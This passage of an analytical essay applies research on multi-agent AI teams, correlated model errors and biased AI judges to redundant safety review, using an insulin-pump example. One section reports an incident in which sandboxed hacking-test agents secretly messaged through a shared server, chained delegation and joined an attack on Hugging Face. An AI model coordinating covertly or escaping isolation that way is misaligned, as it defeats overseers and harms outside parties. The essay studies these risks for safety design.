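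- In flat systems, agents talk in both directions. In Camel, one agent gives instructions, another carries them out, and they refine the result over several rounds.
- In hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent settles the answer. In MAD, two debaters argue and a judge decides.

The teams wrote programs, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better. The researchers made a worker faulty without telling the other agents. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would introduce hard-to-spot errors, or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines.

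Without a fault, all three kinds of system scored about 61 out of 100 on average. With a fault, the hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points, the flat ones 10.5 and the linear ones 23.7. These losses are 9, 17 and 39 per cent of the original scores. The paper's abstract mislabels the point losses as percentages.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. This explanation fits their programming results better than hierarchy alone does. When the researchers corrupted messages in systems running on GPT-3.5, the hierarchical system MAD lost 8.5 points. AgentVerse, a hierarchical system in which a critic makes the final decision on a solver's work, lost 23.2 points, the same as the linear system MetaGPT.

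MAD's judge was never the faulty agent. In other systems, a fault in an agent that directs the work did more damage than a fault in a worker. MetaGPT's programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. AgentVerse's arithmetic score fell from 28 to 20 when the solver was faulty, to 14 when the solver and critic were both faulty, and to 12 when the solver and planner were both faulty. So the agent at the top can protect a team from its workers' errors and still be a single point of failure.

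The researchers also compared two teams of four on the arithmetic problems. Depending on the type of fault, a team with a leader and three workers fell from 36 points to 30 or 28, and a team whose members all talked to each other fell from 28 to 20 or 16. The team with a leader solved three or four fewer problems, and the other team four or six fewer. With only 50 problems in the test, this difference is weak evidence for having a leader.

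A linear system can recover most of its lost performance without changing how its agents are connected. Rewriting the coder's instructions cut Self-collaboration's programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. Adding an inspector that reads and corrects every message raised it to 74.4, and also letting every agent challenge the others' work raised it to 75.0. The inspector was looking for planted errors, however, which may be easier for a model to recognise than its own (the next section discusses errors that models share).

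### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, planted no faults. They asked when a team outperforms a single agent, and gave both the same total budget for reasoning. The revised version of their study covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks and five arrangements. One arrangement is a single agent, and the others are teams:

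- Independent agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and cross-checks what comes back.
- In peer debate, all the agents exchange answers over several rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between workers.

The study's best-known result is about error amplification. Kim and colleagues used the record of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, and set the figure for a single agent at 1. The last column below compares each arrangement's task failure rate with that of a single agent.

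| Arrangement | Error amplification | Average success | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peer debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Independent agents therefore failed about 18 per cent more tasks than one agent, not 17 times as many. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams in general, and the average success rates imply an even lower ratio for teams that compare answers. Centralised teams amplified errors least, but teams that used peer debate succeeded slightly more often.

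The task mattered much more than the arrangement. On financial analysis, where different agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time, every kind of team did 57 to 81 per cent better than a single agent. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting problems from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 per cent for hybrid teams and 70 per cent for independent agents. A single agent can craft a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting. A centralised team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among different agents and used much of its budget on messages. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, every kind of team did 2 to 15 per cent worse than a single agent.

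Averaged over all the task sets, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent. The best-supported pattern is that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that threshold holds for newer models, teams will help with fewer tasks as single agents improve.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success from the properties of the AI model, the team and the task. It explains about 37 per cent of the variation in success across configurations held back for testing. A simpler version using only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing. The full model picks the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the held-back configurations, but these come from the same six task sets, and it predicts success rates poorly on a new task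 set. On two of the six sets, each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

### Lost and altered messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, left the agents alone and interfered with their messages, which went missing or arrived late, incomplete, out of date or altered. They carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They used three arrangements:

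- The sequential team is a chain from a planner to a worker, a verifier and an agent that makes the final decision.
- The flat team is the same chain with one extra link, which takes the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent.
- The hierarchical team has a supervisor that gives the worker its task, then verifies the evidence and decides.

When faults were present, the flat team completed 53.0 per cent of its tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for the sequential team and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchical team. In matched runs, switching to the flat design fixed 19 to 27 per cent of failures, while switching models fixed at most 4.5 per cent.

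Part of the flat team's advantage is built into the experiment. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test affected the message that hands over the worker's evidence, and the extra link carried an undamaged copy around the fault. When that message was lost, the flat team's success rate was more than 66 percentage points higher than the other teams'. When the fault came earlier, before the extra link had evidence to carry, the difference was less than one point. In a second comparison, only two of the five kinds of fault affected the handover, and the flat team's average advantage over the sequential team works out to about 22 points. In a small test in which the fault reached every path, the flat team went from succeeding in all 18 runs to failing in all 18.

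The scoring may also overstate the failures. On some tasks, a run counted as a success only if the right answer and the expected evidence had both arrived. In one of the study's examples, the team gave the right answer but failed because three pieces of evidence were missing.

A team without the extra link could sometimes recover by looking again. On website administration tasks, an agent that lost a table of results partway through its work might request another. This happened in 82 of 110 matched runs by sequential and hierarchical teams, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. The other 28 runs had no later table, and all of them failed. No agent looked at the website again after the final handover, and every team without the extra link failed if the final handover message was lost.

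Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. Among failures with full records, 76 per cent of those caused by incomplete content were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of trouble. Losing the final handover never caused a silent failure. The extra link cut the overall failure rate from about 95 to 32 per cent in comparable runs, but silent failures fell only from 17.6 to 16.6 per cent of runs. In another test, the flat team completed every task despite the faults, but in 97 per cent of runs an agent accepted wrong evidence. Perrow's warning that backups can hide faults applies here too.

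### Separate routes and comparing reviewers

The three studies use the same labels for different designs. The judge in MAD receives answers from two debaters, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor receives one worker's answer and has no other to compare it with. Camel's flat team revises a single answer, while Kim and colleagues' debaters each contribute their own. The table below sorts the designs by how many separate routes lead to the final decision and whether any agent compares the answers from those routes. Results can be compared only within each study.

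| Study | Its label | Separate routes | Someone compares versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Linear | 1 | No | Lost 23.7 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Flat | 1 | No | Lost 10.5 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Hierarchical | 2 or more | Yes | Lost 5.5 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Independent | Several | No | 37.0% success |
| Kim and colleagues | Centralised | Several | Yes | 46.3% success |
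| Kim and colleagues | Peer debate | Several | Yes | 47.7% success |
| Kim and colleagues | Hybrid | Several | Yes | 45.2% success |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sequential | 1 | No | 3.3% success |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hierarchical | 1 | No | 3.2% success |
| Zhou and colleagues | Flat | 2, after the worker | Possible, not required | 53.0% success |

These two features explain most of the apparent conflict. The hierarchical teams that did well had several routes and a reviewer that compared answers, and the ones that did badly had neither. Zhou and colleagues' sequential and hierarchical teams share the same features despite their different labels, and their results are almost identical. Kim and colleagues' three teams that compare answers are within 2.5 percentage points of one another, while the independent agents, whose answers nobody compares, are at least eight points behind. Independent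 agents were also the worst team on five of the six task sets. On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, they did 2 per cent better than a single agent, while centralised teams did 19 per cent worse.

Adding a second route and comparing the copies solve different problems. If a warning at the pump company is lost on one route, a second route is enough, because the director can act on the copy that arrives. Garbled warnings are harder to handle. Suppose two managers each pass on the software examiner's report, and each independently garbles it 20 per cent of the time. Both copies are then correct 64 per cent of the time, only one is wrong 32 per cent, and both are wrong 4 per cent.

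If the director staples the copies together and any wrong copy misleads him, he is wrong 36 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent with only one manager. If he notices that the copies differ and picks one at random, he is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. If he asks the examiner whenever they differ, he is wrong at most 4 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues' aggregator does something like stapling. Zhou and colleagues tested something like asking the examiner, using a check that rejects bad evidence and fetches it again. In 18 runs with a corrupted handover, the sequential team succeeded every time with the check and never without it. The check made no difference when the same fault also corrupted the second delivery.

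The two features, routes and comparison, do not explain why Huang and colleagues' flat systems did better than their linear ones. Two-way conversation may itself matter, because an agent that receives bad work can send it back. But the flat systems' lead is not consistent. When the researchers corrupted messages in systems running on GPT-3.5, the flat systems lost slightly more in programming than the linear ones, about 32 points against 29. The flat systems also lost more when the same test was run with Llama 3.1. The hierarchical systems did best in both cases. The two features also do not explain why teams excel at financial analysis and fail at crafting.

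This sorting is also easier once the results are known, and some systems, such as AgentVerse, are hard to classify. A proper test would vary one feature at a time, for example by giving Zhou and colleagues' supervisor a second worker, or by instructing Kim and colleagues' orchestrator to join answers without checking them. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) uses such a design to study authority. Its flat and hierarchical teams have the same workers, critic and shared record, and differ only in how the manager decides who works next.

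### Links that carry errors

Other studies disagree about whether adding links makes a team safer. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that teams with more agents and more links between them better withstand random agent failures. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) finds that errors quickly take over teams that are highly connected or communicate through a hub, but build up more slowly in decentralised ones.

*From Spark to Fire* models an error like an infection. In each round, it passes along a link at rate β, and agents that hold it drop it at rate δ. The error grows at first if

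β × ρ > δ,

where ρ (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who talks to whom) measures how strongly the team is connected. For five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone talks to everyone, 2 if four agents talk only to a hub, and about 1.7 if they form a chain in which neighbours talk in both directions. If an error passes along a link at a rate of 10 per cent, agents in the fully connected team must drop it at a rate above 40 per cent to keep it from spreading. The hub needs 20 per cent and the chain about 17 per cent.

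The two findings are compatible because a link can carry either a correction or a mistake. More links help when an agent stops responding, but do harm when an agent is persuasively wrong. The pump company's lattice also carried both warnings and false alarms. A hub that checks what it receives can stop an error, as the judge in MAD does, but a hub that accepts the error passes it to every agent connected to it.

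*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the damage from an error depends on where it enters and whose output the team uses, as well as on who talks to whom. This fits the harm done by AgentVerse's faulty planner and the importance of timing in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

A shared store of information can also spread errors, because agents that all rely on the same entry have only one source between them. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, cites a study called MedSentry in which teams that worked from a shared pool were the most vulnerable to spreading errors, while decentralised teams stopped local errors from spreading.

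Some evidence also favours two-way conversation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jia and colleagues planted artificial faults in three kinds of team. Teams with feedback loops neutralised more than 40 per cent of the faults that made a linear team collapse. Stronger models were not always more robust.

A common weakness of these comparisons is that a better-connected team may do better simply because it does more work. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that changing who talks to whom also changes how many messages a team sends, unless the researchers hold the budget constant. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every arrangement the same reasoning budget.

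### Catastrophic errors, long operation and agents with their own aims

None of the three main studies weights errors by the harm they do. A clumsy translation counts as much as a dangerous program with the same score, and a team gets the same mark for rejecting good work as for accepting bad work. The studies therefore cannot show which arrangement misses fewer hazards or which causes fewer false stops. Huang and colleagues came closest to measuring false stops in a test with no faulty agent. Self-collaboration's programming score fell from 76.2 to 74.6 when agents could challenge one another, a small drop that may be due to chance.

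Detecting rare catastrophes would take far more tests. A team that succeeds in all 18 of its runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 15 per cent. Zhou and colleagues' 29,000 runs are a much larger sample, but they repeat the same 100 tasks, so they would not reveal a hazard that none of those tasks contains.

The runs were also short. Kim and colleagues' single agents took about 7 turns on average, and their hybrid teams took about 44. A company might rely on a reviewing agent for years, and nearly everything it reviewed would be safe. These experiments cannot show whether such an agent would start to approve work without reading it properly, or how long the lapse would go unnoticed.

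The agents also had no aims of their own. Huang and colleagues' faulty agents hid their errors because they were instructed to. They did not look for the most careless reviewer, save their errors for an important task or cooperate with a second faulty agent. The agents in the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues were all trying to complete the task.

A team's success at a task can also be a poor guide to whether it behaves acceptably. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports this result in its title. In its simulated consultancy, changing which agents could email one another had little effect on their proposals' scores. To learn which arrangement would best protect the pump company's patients, researchers would need to include an agent that gains from releasing the pump, let it face the same reviewers many times, and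 count dangerous pumps released separately from safe pumps blocked.

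## Whether findings about human organisations hold for AI agents

Until somebody runs that experiment, a company that wants AI agents to review its pumps has to rely partly on evidence about human reviewers. Much of that evidence depends on facts about people. A second signature helps if the two signers judge separately, but it helps less if each can leave the work to the other, if both worry about their careers, or if they are loyal to the same colleagues. A chain of command is attractive partly because people communicate slowly and expert reviewers are expensive. AI agents differ from people on each of these points, sometimes in ways that make redundancy less effective.

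Researchers disagree about how useful the comparison is. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers should learn from the study of human organisations but adapt its lessons to machines. For example, a reward function (the score that designers train a system to maximise) shapes an agent's incentives, much as a contract shapes an employee's. The paper proposes that a borrowed principle is worth having if agents that follow it do better, on average over a set of tasks, than agents under a baseline arrangement. It supports its case with arguments and examples but does not carry out this test.

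Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that comparing AI agents to human organisations is misleading on the point that matters most for redundancy. Agents built on similar models share blind spots, so when several agree, they may all be wrong in the same way, and a human operator will think the system is working. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to agents that supervise other agents in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*. Yet Landau or the US Navy would have recognised their remedies, which are diverse sources of evidence, several paths of observation and separate authority for each supervisor. The main disagreement is over whether agents can supply the separate judgement that these remedies need.

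Arguments that borrow from human organisations also need accurate claims about those organisations. Google DeepMind argued that one of its models could not secretly cause severe harm, partly on the grounds that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls this premise an "intuitive analogy" with little evidence behind it. The outside reviewers' counterexamples include Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release, although nobody had hidden anything.

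### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who compared team arrangements.) They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 42 per cent of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent at random.

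These figures matter when somebody compares agents' answers to find errors. Suppose the pump company's director asks two agents which of four components caused the repeated dose, and each names a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4 per cent of the time. If they also pick among the wrong components at random, the director gets matching wrong answers 1.3 per cent of the time. At Helm's rate of agreement, the share of matching wrong answers rises to 2.4 per cent. If the agents also tend to fail on the same cases, so that both are wrong 13 per cent of the time, that share rises to 7.8 per cent.

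A reviewer who can only approve or refuse can be wrong about a case in only one way, so two agents that both miss a hazard always agree. For such reviewers, the important figure is how often both fail on the same case, which the agreement rates do not measure. A newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), comes closer to this figure. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of its questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

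If fifteen models were each right only 75 per cent of the time but erred independently, a majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The legal result is therefore strong evidence of shared errors, but weaker evidence against voting in general. The vote gave the worst model's answers the same weight as the best model's, and a company cannot know which model is best until it has tested them on questions with known answers.

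At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. If fifteen people guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The models' result therefore gives little support to serial approval, under which one dissenter can stop a release, unless the company can tell a lone correct answer from a lucky guess.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 hard problems and found 160 that none of them solved. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers to each of these problems, about 23 per cent would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 per cent. A director who compared the models' answers would have noticed a problem when they differed, but not when all 37 models gave the same wrong answer.

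Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Kim, Garg and colleagues' estimates imply that two Helm models from different developers would give the same answer on 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong if both were of average accuracy, and on about 74 per cent if both were one standard deviation better than average. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between those two models, so a buyer can't always tell from the developers' names whether two reviewers are nearly the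 same.

Running one model several times is no substitute for independent checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which code written by a single model varied less than the human-written code in its training data. Changing the model's instructions or making its choices more random did not solve the problem.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant needed only one firm's approval, as under parallel approval. If twenty firms chose independently, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview, but with the models about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure false stops alone, but it shows that twenty AI reviewers can provide far fewer than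 twenty independent chances of approval.

Human experts make errors in common too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. The pump company needs to know whether two agents fail together more often than two of its human examiners, but none of these studies compares agents with humans on the same hazards.

### AI judges favour similar models

An agent reviewing another's work can miss a hazard if both make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a judge that marks an answer as right if it matches the judge's own. Such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts the errors they share, and underrates more accurate models because it rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong. So a strong agent reviewing a weaker one will tend to let hazards through, while a weak agent reviewing a stronger one will tend to cause false stops.

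Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read written answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Their measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

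similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine judges then marked the answers of 39 models to up to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models deserve high marks and also resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama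 model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

This bias could grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to come mainly from the hard cases in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The models are now old, the questions were multiple-choice, and Goel and colleagues caution that their results are only correlational.

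In the same paper, Goel and colleagues also found a benefit from diversity when they had weak models label training data for stronger ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and it rose most where the two models had initially made different mistakes. The stronger models gained some knowledge that only the weaker ones had before. Similarly, a mediocre pump reviewer with blind spots different from the first reviewer's may be a better second check than an excellent one with the same blind spots.

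### Safety techniques that could fail together

Developers also use several techniques to make a model safe, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works only if the techniques do not all have the same weaknesses.

Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

- Developers are unwilling to bear its cost.
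- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Later training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

They then judged which conditions threaten each of seven techniques.

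| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
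| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker models, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions, so using all three adds little protection against those five. These techniques also need few resources and fit easily into current training. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, the failure of good behaviour to carry over, so in theory they are a better pair.

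Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement rather than experiments. Counting conditions also doesn't show how likely each one is. Some entries in their table are debatable. They list iterated amplification there as safe from deception and collusion, but warn in the text that it may be prone to both. The lesson for the pump company is that two agents from different developers may still share a weakness if both developers relied on human and AI feedback.

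### Agents that were supposed to be separate

Even agents that would judge differently on their own lose their independence if they can talk before judging. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with agents in separate sandboxes, restricted environments for running software. According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them fully. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a research nonprofit, and a contractor from Redwood wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

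The sandboxes shared an internal server from which OpenAI let agents install software, and the agents used it to leave messages. The server resembled the unsealed conduits that linked seemingly separate rooms in nuclear plants. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents left notes on the server during training in May, and that they found another way to use it after OpenAI rebuilt it in early July.

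The agents also developed a chain of delegation that OpenAI had not designed. One agent issued about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated further work. In a sample of 30 agents, investigators found that nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from this one. Treating those nine agents' results as nine separate findings would have overstated the evidence.

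Giving each agent its own problem to solve did not keep the agents independent either. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. A designer therefore cannot assume that agents will stay independent because each gets its own score.

This was an extreme case. The test called for hacking, OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, and most of the agents it launched did not use the message board. Agents reviewing pumps would have less reason to seek one another out. The investigation also covered only one week, within limits set by OpenAI. But the case does show that a company should check its agents' actual communications before multiplying their miss rates together.

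The investigators faced the same problem in their own work. They had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity they were studying. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying they might not have noticed if it had lied to them, though they had seen no case of this. They did see a more ordinary weakness. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the reasoning of the agents it was examining. The model was checking work after reading the case for it, like a nurse who has already heard her colleague's answer.

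### Effort

Sagan's guards and the children's nurses could save themselves work by relying on a colleague. An agent doesn't get bored or want to go home, and the company can start a fresh copy for every design. Agents therefore lack some of the usual reasons for shirking, but their attention might still slip for other reasons. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that agents can lose track of a task when they have a lot of text to handle, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions can change what they do. Telling an agent that "another reviewer will also check this design" might therefore make it less thorough, even if it has no reason to save effort.

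The company can measure this effect more easily than a hospital could. It can give the same 1,000 designs with planted faults to agents that expect a second review and to agents that do not. If the first group misses 25 per cent of the faults and the second misses 20 per cent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the studies discussed here ran this test for safety reviews, so the miss rate of an agent working alone is only a provisional guide to how it will perform in a lattice.

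Agents may also be more likely than people to lapse at the same time. If two human reviewers are tested yearly and lapse independently at the rate assumed earlier, both are out of action 0.1 per cent of the time. If two agents run on the same model and a faulty update disables both at once, the figure is 2.5 per cent.

### Incentives and loyalty

The auditors in Gujarat reported falsely because the factories chose and paid them. An AI agent has no fee to lose and no bonus for the head of product development to threaten, but training can bias it in a similar way. Bisconti and colleagues warn that models learn to agree with people because agreement often scores better in training than disagreement. If all the company's agents learned this, they would be inclined to approve a pump whose documents show that the company wants to release it. Giving each agent a different superior would not help,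 because the bias comes from training.

The people who run the agents also still have careers, which can depend on getting designs approved. Suppose an agent approves a hazardous pump 20 per cent of the time, and its verdict varies randomly from one run to the next. If the head of development can run it up to five times and keep the first approval, he will get one for 67 per cent of hazardous pumps. Rerunning the agent would not help him if it always gave the same verdict on the same design, but then a second copy would add nothing as a check. Someone outside product development therefore needs to control the agents' instructions and keep a record of every run.

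Findings about loyalty in human organisations are harder to apply to AI agents. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to mean a pattern of behaviour, without implying human-like intent. In Goel and colleagues' study, AI judges favoured models similar to themselves without any bond between them, probably because the judges accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. Rotating staff or appointing an outsider can weaken loyalty among people, but these measures won't correct the AI judges' bias unless the new reviewer makes different mistakes.

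Loyalty to a profession can also help people resist pressure from their employer. Two of Thiokol's engineers kept arguing against the Challenger launch after their managers had stopped listening. An AI agent might or might not persist like this, depending on its training and instructions, and a company that wants persistent objectors would have to test for it. The company can also make persistence unnecessary by automatically sending the agent's objection to someone the managers cannot overrule.

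### Speed and cost

Agents can read and write much faster than people, which removes one of the main advantages of a hierarchy. A human director relies on summaries, which can leave out a warning, but an agent could read all four examiners' full reports on every design. Fast communication also spreads mistakes. More than 50 agents had posted on the OpenAI message board within hours of the first message, so every reviewer may have read a persuasive error by the time a person notices it.

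Using AI agents does not speed up the people at the top. Two agents as accurate and as independent as the original pump reviewers would disagree on nearly a fifth of designs, and somebody has to settle those disagreements. Even if the agents cost almost nothing to run, the lattice uses up the time of the few engineers who can tell which agent is right.

Xian and colleagues note that companies often become less efficient as they grow, partly because they cannot replicate their best managers. A company can copy a good AI reviewer as often as it likes, but every copy has the same blind spots, so the scarce resource is a reviewer that makes different mistakes. The money saved on staff would be better spent on another test bench or a different kind of test than on a tenth copy of the same agent.

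### Blind reviews, planted faults and replacements

AI agents may still be better suited than people to redundant checks in some respects. The children's nurses almost always knew a colleague's answer before they checked it. With AI agents, a company can remove the first agent's verdict and reasoning from every file before the second agent sees it. It can also ask a fresh copy of an agent to review the same design again, whereas a human reviewer would remember her earlier decision. Both measures work only if the agents have no hidden way to communicate.

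Frequent testing is also cheaper with AI agents. If the company gives an agent a planted fault every day instead of every year, and the lapse rate stays the same, the share of time the agent spends lapsed falls from 2.5 per cent to about 0.007 per cent. This applies only to lapses that planted faults reveal, and only if the agent cannot tell a planted fault from a real one.

The company can use the same tests to choose reviewers that fail on different cases. If it gives 500 planted faults to twenty models, it can compare all 190 possible pairs and pick the pair with the fewest faults that both models miss. With so many pairs, the best score will probably be partly luck, so the company should test that pair again on new faults. A hospital could hardly compare its nurses this way. The company can also replace a weak agent everywhere in an afternoon, whereas a hospital could not replace a weak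 checker on every ward that quickly. The new agent may still share the old one's errors.

People have to write the planted faults and can only include the kinds they have thought of. Gradient Institute therefore recommends combining AI reviewers with human review and checks based on fixed rules. For the insulin pump, a short program could compare every dose in the test log with the dose the pump was supposed to give. It would flag the repeated dose without having to judge whether the test bench was to blame.
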